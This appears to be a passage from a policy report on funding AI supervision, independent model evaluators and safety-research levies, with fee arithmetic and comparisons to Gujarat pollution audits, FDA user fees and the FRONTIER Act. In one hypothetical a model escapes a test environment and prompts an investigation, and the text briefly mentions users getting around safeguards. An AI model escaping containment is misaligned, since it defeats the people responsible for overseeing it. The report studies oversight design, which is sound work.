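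The formula works, but its wording is a poor model for other drafters. One sentence describes the groups' shares as 5, 15 and 30 percent of half the hours, which would leave half the supervision unallocated. The regulation also defines "the Supervisory Component" as the amount for a single firm, but calculates the regulatory component by subtracting "the Supervisory Component" from the total cost and dividing the remainder by the number of firms. The department has to subtract the hours of all the firms together. If it subtracted only the hours of the firm being billed, it would collect $15.7 million in this example to cover costs of $10 million.

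Lawyers who advise the industry dislike the formula for other reasons. Cabral, Weed and Castañeda (2023), in *NYDFS' Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity*, object that it uses size as a stand-in for complexity, although a large firm with a simple business may need less supervision than a small firm with a complex one. They also complain that the superintendent decides how much of the department's overheads to include in the fee, so a firm thinking of entering the market can't predict its bill. The department says it will review the boundaries between the size groups every year, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. That may make the groups fairer, but it also makes future bills harder to predict.

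The objection about size is stronger for AI, because revenue is a reasonable measure of a developer's ability to pay but a much worse measure of how much supervision it needs. A developer with $1 billion in revenue might release a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, and the supervisor would then have to spend more time on that developer than on a much richer company with a weaker model.

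Size groups also work poorly when there are only a few payers. With the same five AI developers and $20 million budget, if supervisory hours account for $12 million, the largest developer is alone in the large group and owes $8.8 million. The $60 billion and $30 billion developers are in the medium group and owe $3.4 million each. The other two are in the small group and owe $2.2 million each.

Suppose the $60 billion firm grows just enough to move into the large group. The largest developer's bill falls to $5.2 million because another firm now shares its group's costs. The $30 billion firm's bill rises from $3.4 million to $5.2 million because it is now alone in its group, although its business hasn't changed. These jumps are smaller with 20 firms, but a supervisor with five should charge in direct proportion to revenue rather than by group.

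New York's billing schedule is easier to copy. Under the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Billing and Assessment Process*, each virtual-currency firm receives four quarterly bills, each for about a quarter of its estimated annual charge, then a final bill or credit when the Department of Financial Services knows its actual costs. If five developers split an estimated $20 million in proportion to revenue and supervision cost $22 million, the largest would owe another $1.5 million and the smallest another $5,000. The system was still running in June 2026, with calculation charts posted for the current fiscal year, according to CryptoSlate's *New York NYDFS Virtual Currency Assessment Regulation*.

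### Charging some work by the hour

Many regulators bill a company directly for work that concerns only that company and divide the remaining costs among all the companies they regulate. Under the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Special Assessments*, the superintendent can decide that one virtual-currency firm should bear the cost of an examination. The department then bills that firm for the examiners' time multiplied by their average cost. The state's casino regulator first covers its costs with investigation fees and its other income. It then divides the rest among casinos according to how many gaming positions each has, under Public.Law's *N.Y. Racing, Pari-Mutuel Wagering and Breeding Law Section 1350*.

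The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's mix of hourly bills and annual fees works the same way on a much larger scale. Its fee rule for fiscal 2025 set the rate at $318 an hour, and the annual fee was more than $5 million for each operating reactor. Before a 2019 law, the commission had to recover about 90 percent of its budget through fees. The law raised that to roughly all of its budget, apart from a list of excluded activities.

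An hourly rate depends heavily on which costs the agency includes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, charges $137 an hour for special examinations in 2026, according to its *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments*. IFP's figure of $350,000 a year for a technical employee comes to about $194 an hour, if that person works 1,800 billable hours a year. An AI supervisor that charged the OCC's rate would lose about $57 on every billable hour, and the other developers would have to make up the difference through their annual fees.

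Hourly billing is fairer when one developer causes unusual costs. If a company's model escapes from a test environment and ten investigators spend six months finding out why, the investigation costs about $1.75 million. If costs were split by revenue alone, the $300 billion developer would pay three quarters of that even if the model belonged to another company.

But the annual fee should cover the time a supervisor spends receiving and reading incident reports. RAISE requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and they often have to judge whether an event qualifies. A company that expects an invoice for each report will be tempted to decide that it doesn't. The supervisor should charge by the hour only when it opens a formal investigation, and even then it could waive the charge for a developer that reported promptly.

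### When there are only a few payers

A bank regulator can spread its costs over hundreds or thousands of institutions, so it depends little on any one of them. In the five-firm example, one developer supplies 75 percent of the supervisor's income. If that developer disputes its first quarterly bill, the supervisor doesn't receive $3.75 million of the $5 million it expected.

New York's utility law only partly protects the regulator against late payment. A company that demands a hearing owes no interest until 30 days after the decision, so it can delay payment interest-free by contesting a bill. An AI law could require developers to pay a bill before contesting it, with interest on any refund. It could also let the supervisor build up a reserve. Three months' spending, or $5 million, would cover one missed payment from the largest developer and leave $1.25 million.

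Appropriating the budget in advance, as the utility rules require, protects the supervisor better than either alternative. The treasury then carries the risk of late payment, so the supervisor can still pay its staff if a developer withholds its money.

If the largest developer stops being liable, the other four have to cover the whole $20 million, and their bills quadruple. The $60 billion firm would pay $12 million instead of $3 million, and the $1 billion firm would pay $200,000 instead of $50,000. Each bill would still be only 0.02 percent of the firm's revenue. But a company that had budgeted $3 million would be annoyed, and might question whether the supervisor needs so many staff.

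A developer is unlikely to leave New York to avoid the fee. RAISE applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so moving the company's headquarters wouldn't exempt it. The company would have to turn away its New York customers. If those customers supplied 5 percent of the largest developer's revenue, that developer would give up $15 billion in revenue to save $15 million in fees.

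A merger is a more realistic way for a payer to disappear. If the $60 billion and $30 billion developers merged, equal shares would rise from $4 million to $5 million each. The merged company would pay $3 million less than the two did separately, and the other three would each pay $1 million more. With shares based on revenue, the merged company would owe $4.5 million, the same as the two owed before, and nobody else's bill would change. This is a strong practical argument for using revenue in an industry where companies often buy each other.

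The law also needs a rule for developers that enter or leave partway through a year. New York charges a virtual-currency firm for a full quarter if it holds a license for any part of that quarter, while the OCC prorates its charges. Either approach would work for AI. A developer that leaves should still owe its share of the year-end correction. Otherwise, if the year's bills were too low, its competitors could have to pay its share of the shortfall.

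### Keeping the budget under control

A supervisor that can pass on all its costs has little reason to economize. It can hire more staff, take on a larger share of its parent department's overheads, and bill a few politically unpopular companies for all of it. New York's phrase "all direct and indirect costs" allows this. For example, the Department of Financial Services could charge developers for part of its computer systems, lawyers or rent, and developers would find it hard to check whether their share was fair.

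New York caps each utility company's fee at 1 percent of its in-state revenue, and each telephone company's at a third of 1 percent. A similar cap would do almost nothing to limit AI developers' fees, because 1 percent of the five firms' $400 billion in revenue is $4 billion, or 200 times the supervisor's budget.

A limit on fee growth would be more useful. When Congress raised the share of the nuclear regulator's budget that fees must cover, it also capped the annual fee for each operating reactor at its 2015 level plus inflation. The cap protects the remaining plants when others close, because the commission can't raise their fees above it to make up the lost revenue. If the commission needs more than the capped fees bring in, it has to cut spending or ask Congress for the rest.

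An AI supervisor probably shouldn't have a cap that tight. Inflation has little to do with how fast models improve, and a budget that suits today's systems could be far too small two years later. A legislature could instead set the total for three years, let the supervisor raise it by up to 20 percent a year if it publishes its reasons, and require a vote for anything more. Starting from $20 million, that would allow $28.8 million in the third year. An annual account of staff hours by type of work would let developers and the public see where the money went.

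The federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan would leave funding increases to Congress's annual spending votes. If Congress instead recovered the draft's $100 million a year from the five developers in proportion to their revenue, each would pay 0.025 percent of its revenue, which is $75 million for the largest and $250,000 for the smallest.

For such a fee to work, Congress would have to settle questions that the RAISE Act leaves open. The statute should say what each developer's share is based on and whether the agency can spend the money it collects or must wait for an appropriation. It should also address developers that already pay a state. RAISE lets DIGIT accept compliance with equivalent federal rules in place of its own incident reporting, which should reduce DIGIT's workload. Because the New York fee covers only actual costs, developers would then pay less there, provided that DIGIT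 shrank along with its workload.

### How little the fee changes developers' behavior

If the supervisor costs $20 million a year, each of the five developers takes in enough revenue to cover its share in about 26 minutes. No developer will change its plans because of a fee that small. If the supervisor were five times as large, each developer's share would still be only a little over two hours of revenue.

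A safer developer also doesn't pay a lower fee. If the largest developer dismissed 50 safety researchers who each cost $350,000 a year, it would save $17.5 million a year and still owe the same $15 million. If the cuts later led to an accident, it might have to pay a couple of million dollars more for an investigation.

A supervisor could offer discounts for good conduct, but the fees are too small for a discount to be much of an incentive. Halving the largest developer's bill would save it $7.5 million, the cost of about 21 technical employees, and the other four developers would have to make up the difference. If they split it in proportion to revenue, the $60 billion firm alone would pay an extra $4.5 million, even if its own models were no less safe. The fee works better simply as a way to pay for supervisors, who can then influence developers through inspections, published findings and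 penalties.

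## Paying for evaluations while keeping evaluators independent

A supervisor's staff can read safety frameworks and incident reports, but someone also has to test the models and check whether developers follow their own rules. Most current proposals give this work to outside evaluators that the developers pay. The danger comes from letting the developer also choose and replace the evaluator, rather than from payment alone, because an evaluator that wants next year's contract has a reason to write a lenient report.

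Four arrangements divide these powers differently.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Developer hires from a licensed list | The developer, from firms the government has approved | The developer | The developer, or the government by revoking the license |
| Pooled fund assigns | The fund | Developers, through the fund | The fund |
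| Public agency tests and bills | The agency, which uses its own staff or contractors | The developer, through a fee | The agency |

The developer controls the model under any funding arrangement, so the law also has to guarantee evaluators access to it. Even an evaluator with secure funding can't do much with a restricted account and two days' notice.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these powers matters comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, a court had required heavily polluting plants there to submit yearly audits from auditors they hired and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

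Gujarat already had careful rules for hiring auditors from a licensed list. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest audit cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At that price, an auditor could make money only by skipping measurements.

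The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept hiring their own auditors. The others had to accept auditors whom the researchers assigned at random. The researchers paid these auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

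In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, which let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean.

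Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The old system's main problem was therefore its incentives, which stricter screening of auditors would not have fixed.

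About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than at the comparison plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that ran the study, reports this as a 28 percent reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

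The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is because plants responded to honest reports when they expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

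The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checked its work, an auditor could take the higher pay without auditing more accurately. Back-checks would be less effective if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped, but every assigned auditor became eligible at the same time, leaving none without bonuses for comparison.

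The extra cost was about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. But the central pool came from research funds, so the experiment didn't test a compulsory charge on the plants.

Gujarat came closer to such a charge in 2015, when it adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state. Software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a set price, according to J-PAL. But the state left out the on-site back-checks. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, found that officials were still examining the reports themselves four years later. Nobody has shown that the reports stayed accurate without back-checks, and the logic of the experiment gives reason to doubt that they did.

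Other Indian states studied the reform but didn't copy it, partly because they had no auditors to reassign. That may change under national rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025). The rules require random assignment and bar auditors from having a financial interest in the companies they audit, but leave the fees to later guidelines.

### What carries over to AI

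AI evaluators have at least as strong a motive to please their clients as Gujarat's auditors had. An auditor that lost one factory could look for work at hundreds of others, but an evaluator that upsets one of five large developers loses a fifth of its possible clients. Certification alone didn't keep the auditors honest, so there is little reason to expect that licensing alone would keep AI evaluators honest.

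Random assignment is harder to copy because the experiment drew on about 40 audit firms, whereas only a handful of organizations may be able to test what information a model can provide about biological weapons. If only three evaluators were qualified, a developer could cultivate good relations with all of them. One might also be ruled out because its staff used to work for the developer or still own its shares.

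Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems and pass its security checks. Duflo and colleagues suggest that regulators in complex fields assign auditors for longer than a year. An AI supervisor could assign an evaluator to a developer for two or three years and then replace it with another, which would limit both the time spent on set-up and the chance that evaluator and developer become too close.

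Back-checks are probably the most valuable part to copy, but they need the most adaptation. Gujarat's colleges measured the same pollutant at the same pipe with the same method as the auditors. In AI evaluation, two honest teams can test the same model's hacking skills and get very different results because one built better tools for the model. If the supervisor paid evaluators for matching the back-check, it could punish an evaluator for finding a danger that the back-check missed.

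The supervisor can check for fabricated scores and missed dangers separately. One team could rerun a sample of the original tests with the same code, on the same saved version of the model, to check that the reported scores are real. Another could test the model from scratch to look for dangers the evaluator missed. Evaluators should lose pay or their license for fabricated scores, but an honest disagreement between teams should lead to more testing.

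Twenty percent is also too small a sample when there are few evaluations. If five developers each release two major models a year, the supervisor would repeat two of the ten evaluations, and an evaluator responsible for one developer could easily go two years without a check. Repeating half would cost more but still involve only five evaluations a year.

Industrial plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming, so they could run their pollution-control equipment that day. An AI developer could give evaluators a version of its model with stronger safeguards than customers get. Evaluators should therefore also test the model through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer which ones.

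A pollution auditor could compare each reading with a legal limit. AI evaluators often have to judge whether a capability is dangerous enough to matter, and a biased evaluator can understate the danger without falsifying any data. Back-checks can't easily catch this, but it would be harder to do if evaluators had to set their thresholds before seeing the results.

### Evaluation costs and the AI Assessment Fund

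Evaluators seldom publish their prices, and most available figures cover ready-made tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2025) ran 21,730 tests on nine models for about $40,000, or less than $2 per test. Designing new tests and interpreting the results costs much more; the earlier estimate for a single model was $350,000. A full audit of a developer's security and internal controls could easily cost several million dollars.

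*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so an evaluator wouldn't owe its contract to the company whose model it tests. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would bring the founding companies together and provide the initial funding.

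Each company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When Koivula and Tlaie wrote, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. They compare this to what large American companies typically pay for financial audits.

Capital spending has risen sharply since then. According to Fortune's figures from October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a combined total of up to about $740 billion this year. At 0.05 percent, they would contribute $370 million, including about $110 million from Amazon. This is an upper bound because the total includes warehouses and other projects unrelated to general-purpose AI.

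The fund would struggle to spend $370 million well. At IFP's rate, that would pay for more than 1,000 technical employees, roughly ten times as many as Britain's AI Security Institute has. A levy of 0.005 percent on the same four companies would raise about $35 million a year, enough for 100 technical employees. It would be better to start near that level and raise the levy as more people train as evaluators than to build up a surplus that developers could demand back.

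With a pooled fund, an evaluator no longer depends directly on one client, but developers could still pressure the fund. Contributions should therefore be compulsory, and the law should stop developers from appointing a majority of the fund's board or writing the criteria for evaluators, since they could use either power to exclude demanding evaluators.

Some conflicts of interest don't depend on who pays for the evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie note that evaluators may own shares in a developer because they used to work there, or may hope to work there later. They propose rotating evaluators, giving them a protected way to report interference, and sanctioning companies that retaliate. A fund could also ban evaluators from owning shares in the developers they test. A long ban on later working for those developers would do more harm, because few people have the skills to be evaluators and many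 of them would refuse the job on those terms.

Someone would also need to check the fund's work. A developer has a reason to replace a slow or incompetent evaluator, but it couldn't do so if the fund had chosen it. Developers should be able to complain to the supervisor about delays and factual errors, as long as the supervisor decides whether to remove the evaluator.

### Drug-review fees

The United States already has a public agency that charges companies to review their products. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications. They can't choose a different reviewer, and they pay whether or not the agency approves the drug.

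In fiscal 2026, which ended in September, a drug application that included clinical data cost about $4.68 million, and one that didn't cost half as much. Companies also paid about $442,000 a year for each approved prescription product, up to a limit per application. These annual fees are meant to bring in 80 percent of the program's fee revenue and application fees the other 20 percent, so the agency's income stays fairly steady when companies submit fewer applications. A small company can get its first application fee waived.

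The application fee would cover about 13 technical employees for a year at IFP's rate, so it could pay for a thorough evaluation of an AI model. But drug companies run and pay for their own clinical trials, and the FDA mainly reviews the evidence. An AI agency that ran its own tests would do more of the work.

The fees came with review deadlines for the FDA. Every five years the agency and the industry negotiate performance goals, and Congress decides whether to renew the program. Under the current agreement, the FDA aims to review 90 percent of standard applications for new active ingredients within ten months after a 60-day initial check. The target for priority drugs is six months.

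GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The fees paid for more reviewers, but taxes could have done the same. Faster approval benefited patients who needed the drugs as well as the companies.

Researchers disagree about whether the deadlines made drugs less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline as for drugs it approved at other times. This estimate was very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, with a plausible range from 1.3 to almost 28.

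FDA officials disputed the paper's data and conclusions. But *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved shortly before a deadline. It suggests that the deadlines cut short the final stage of discussion, when reviewers deal with the hardest questions.

Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, looked at review times instead and found no link between faster reviews and serious side effects. Both findings could be true, because a well-staffed agency might review most drugs faster without missing anything and still make worse decisions when a deadline is a week away.

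Faster access may have been worth any harm the deadlines did. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that the faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most 56,000. AI regulators shouldn't assume a similar balance. A dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, and the FDA can withdraw it. But a model that helps someone start an epidemic harms people who never used it. And nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it work.

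An AI agency could charge developers a fee without promising them a decision by a fixed date. If Congress wanted a deadline, it could let the agency extend that deadline whenever a test reveals a new danger, and require a public explanation for each extension. The public should also have a say in the agency's goals, because companies that pay for reviews will ask for faster ones.

Congress should also let the agency spend the fees on testing after release. For the first ten years of the drug program, the FDA could spend its fees only on work on new applications, so it had to use other funds to monitor approved drugs. AI models need continued testing because users find new ways around safeguards and developers give the models new tools.

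Drug companies accept the fees partly because they can't sell a drug without approval, and the fees pay for more reviewers, which lets sales start earlier. American AI developers don't currently need approval to release a model, so an evaluation can only reveal problems or give them a little extra credibility. They would have much less reason to support a fee unless customers, insurers or the law began to require evaluation results.

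### The fee for supervising financial auditors

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions of dollars from consulting work for Enron, and Koivula and Tlaie blame that income for Andersen's failure to challenge Enron. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors.

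Public companies fund the board through a pooled charge called the accounting support fee. It works like New York's utility assessment, except that each company's share depends on its market value instead of its revenue. The smallest companies are exempt, investment funds pay a reduced share, and brokers pay separately. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. Accounting firms may not sign a clean audit opinion for a company that is behind on its payments. This gives companies a reason to pay, since a public company without a clean opinion soon has trouble with its investors. An AI law could likewise bar evaluators from certifying a developer that hasn't paid.

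Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, separately from the fee, but a committee of independent directors now chooses the auditor instead of the managers whose accounts the auditor checks. The act also restricted the consulting that auditors can do for the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

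In effect, the United States adopted back-checks without random assignment or central payment. In 2023 inspectors found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinions in 46 percent of the audits inspected. This figure exaggerates the problem, because inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits and a poor audit doesn't mean that the accounts are wrong. It still shows that auditors do a lot of weak work even when they know that someone may inspect it.

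A similar fee would be a modest step for AI. Developers could keep hiring their own evaluators and pay a pooled fee for a public team to repeat some of the tests. This would disrupt existing contracts less than a central fund, and it would work even if developers needed evaluators with very different skills. But developers could still refuse to renew the contract of an evaluator that found too many problems.

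### Audits in Illinois and under the White House accord

The newest American audit requirements mostly let the developer hire the auditor. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, so Illinois has time to add rules on how developers choose and replace their auditors.

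The White House has set a much earlier deadline. Under a voluntary accord signed in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are final.

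Because the accord is voluntary, a company that replaced a critical auditor would risk embarrassment rather than a fine. The companies could make the audits more credible without new legislation. They could hire auditors for three years at a fixed fee, publish that fee, and let the auditors speak directly to the government. They could also follow the rule for listed companies, which must promptly tell investors when they change their financial auditor and describe any recent disagreements with it.

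### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill by Obernolte and Trahan, combines two kinds of audit. For one of them, the version introduced in July would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor and the developer couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment couldn't depend on the results. A developer counts as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

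Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a verifier, an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. While the auditor would check whether a developer follows its framework, the verifier would judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold a report or ask for changes before officials saw it.

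The nonprofit Fathom (2026) says it developed and championed the idea of verifiers with competing methods. While a fellow there, Ball (2025) set out a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that competition would keep costs down and encourage verifiers to invent better tests, whereas a single regulator might impose the same outdated method on everyone.

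Gujarat's auditors competed too, and many plants bought the cheapest favorable report. Ball would have the government audit the verifiers and revoke the licenses of negligent ones. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certification, but the threat had little effect because the regulator didn't systematically check their readings. Competition among verifiers will improve testing only if the government can tell a better test from a more lenient one.

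The FRONTIER Act gives the government some ways to do this. A verifier would lose its license if the models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Officials could also back-check a verifier by ordering an extra assessment to reproduce its findings, but they wouldn't have to do so for any fixed share of assessments. Catastrophes are rare, so without such checks a lenient verifier could keep its license for years before anything exposed it.

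The standard leaves verifiers a lot of discretion. They must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to measure either. A verifier that wants to keep its client could defend almost any answer. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so their main risk is losing their license.

The bill's biggest weakness is that the developer chooses the verifier, and the section on verifiers doesn't regulate their pay or dismissal. The bill bans linking payment to results only in its section on yearly compliance audits. The Commerce Department could use its power to regulate conflicts of interest to write a similar ban for verifiers. But even a verifier paid a fixed fee may soften its report if the developer can replace it with a competitor six months later.

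Congress could fix this and still have verifiers compete. The department could assign each developer a licensed verifier for three years, with a fee fixed in advance, and only the department could remove the verifier early. Verifiers would still compete for licenses, and could earn more assignments through better work. If there were too few verifiers for random assignment, the developer could reject at most one candidate and wouldn't have to give a reason.

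The bill would charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Licensing verifiers and repeating their tests would depend on annual appropriations, except where officials made a developer buy the extra assessment. The accounting board's support fee is a better model for funding these checks on verifiers.

If each of the five developers in the earlier example needed a verification team of 12 people all year, the five teams would cost roughly $21 million at IFP's rate, excluding computing costs. Repeating half the work would require 30 more specialists and add about $10.5 million. The total would still be less than 0.01 percent of the developers' combined revenue of $400 billion. Finding the additional specialists would be much harder than paying them.

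GAO would report each year on whether the verifiers are independent, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The July version of the bill would also have stopped states from imposing new audit duties, which could have affected Illinois's law. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it would no longer override stronger state laws. Developers could then need both a federal verifier and an Illinois auditor. The two governments could let one team do the shared work, but before the first contract is signed, they should agree on who can dismiss the team.

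## Directing the money to safety research

Supervision and evaluation fees pay for defined services, so they leave most basic safety research unfunded. Britain's Gambling Commission budgets for its fees and its research money separately. For 2026/27 it expects £29.9 million in fees from the companies it licenses, which helps pay for regulating them. It also has £2.8 million for research from a levy that the companies owe on top of their fees.

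A levy for AI safety research needs several provisions that a supervision fee does not need. The statute must list research as a purpose, and the money needs its own account. Someone independent of the developers has to choose the projects. Researchers need the right to publish findings that embarrass a company that paid the levy, and conflict-of-interest rules should keep people with a stake in a developer from judging applications.

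### How earmarking works

Suppose Congress wants developers to fund $100 million of safety research a year. It passes a law imposing a levy for that purpose. Developers pay the Treasury, which credits the payments to a separate account. The law can permanently authorize spending from the account or leave the decision to Congress's yearly appropriations, in which case the account is little more than a record of money that Congress may choose to spend. Once the money is available, a grant-maker invites proposals, asks outside experts to score them and pays the winners. It also publishes its income, grants and remaining balance so that Congress can see whether the levy is too high or too low.

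The economist James Buchanan made the classic case for earmarking in 1963. When all taxes go into one general budget, voters have to accept or reject a bundle of services, as if a shop sold bread only together with shoes. An earmarked tax puts a separate price on one service, so voters can ask for more or less of it without changing the other services.

Buchanan's argument works best when the same people pay the tax and use the service, as drivers do when a fuel tax pays for roads. Developers would pay an AI research levy, but most of the benefit would go to the public. Voters might ask for too much research because it looks free to them, and developers would lobby for too little. Earmarking would still show everyone what the research costs, but nobody would weigh that cost against their own benefit.

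The usual objection is that earmarks make budgets rigid. If the levy raises $100 million and researchers have good projects for only $40 million, the other $60 million goes unspent or funds bad ones. If an epidemic begins the same year, the government can't move the money to hospitals without changing the law.

A second objection is that the legislature may cut its other funding for safety research. Suppose the government already spends $80 million a year on AI safety grants. Once the levy takes effect, the appropriations committee notices that the field now has plenty of money and cuts those grants by $60 million.

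| | Before the levy | Levy, no cut | Levy and a $60 million cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing grants | $80 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| Grants from the levy | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Total research | $80 million | $180 million | $120 million |

Developers pay $100 million, but research funding rises by only $40 million because Congress cuts its own contribution by $60 million. The other $60 million of the levy in effect pays for whatever Congress does with the money it saves. Auditors would find nothing wrong with the account, since every dollar of the levy still goes to a safety researcher.

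To make existing grants harder to cut, the statute could release levy money only in years when those grants stay at or above their average for the previous three years. A later Congress could repeal that condition, but it would have to do so openly. The condition also wouldn't stop Congress from withholding increases it would otherwise have made. For example, a new levy would give Congress an easy reason to refuse the larger budget that the administration wants for CAISI.

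The danger is smaller if the government already spends little on safety research. If it spent only $20 million on safety grants before the levy, Congress couldn't cut more than $20 million, and a $100 million levy would add at least $80 million. The levy could also displace private money. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. A company that has to pay a levy for research may well stop making such gifts.

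### Britain's gambling levy

Britain replaced gambling companies' voluntary payments with a research levy in April 2025. Until then, every company had to contribute to research, prevention or treatment as a condition of its license, but the regulator couldn't set the amount. Many companies didn't pay their fair share, according to the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), and people suspected the industry of influencing where the money went. That damaged trust in the research and in the services for people with gambling problems.

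The levy is a percentage of what a company keeps from bets after paying winnings. Online operators pay 1.1 percent, casinos and betting shops 0.5 percent, and bingo halls 0.2 percent, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*. Companies pay by October 1 each year, based on the previous year's figures, and those that would owe less than £10 pay nothing.

Officials expected the gambling levy to raise £90 million to £100 million a year. It raised just under £120 million in its first year, and Murray (2025), then a culture minister, told Parliament that the government would spend all of it on tackling gambling harm. Half goes to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research. AI revenue is growing much faster than gambling revenue, so a percentage levy on developers could exceed its forecast by far more.

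The regulations that created the levy don't specify the 20 percent share for research or the rest of the split. As Peacock (2025) explained to Parliament in *Gambling*, ministers in the culture department and the Treasury can decide how to divide the money between the three purposes. The bodies that receive it decide how to spend their shares. The government will review the split by 2030. This arrangement is somewhat more flexible than earmarking, but a minister under pressure to shorten waiting lists for treatment could take the money from research. Congress could protect AI research from similar pressure by writing a minimum share into the statute and letting officials adjust the rest.

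Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British science, which neither regulates gambling companies nor depends on them. The research share was £22.1 million for 2025/26, just under a fifth of the total raised. By May 2026 it had paid for 32 short reviews of existing evidence, 19 research partnerships, four fellowships in government departments and a new research center, according to Innovate UK's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. In September, about 17 months after the levy began, UKRI's *Gambling harms research grants* offered a further £18 million for projects costing up to £2 million each. Starting with reviews and partnerships made sense in a small field because it let researchers find the gaps and form teams before anyone funded large projects.

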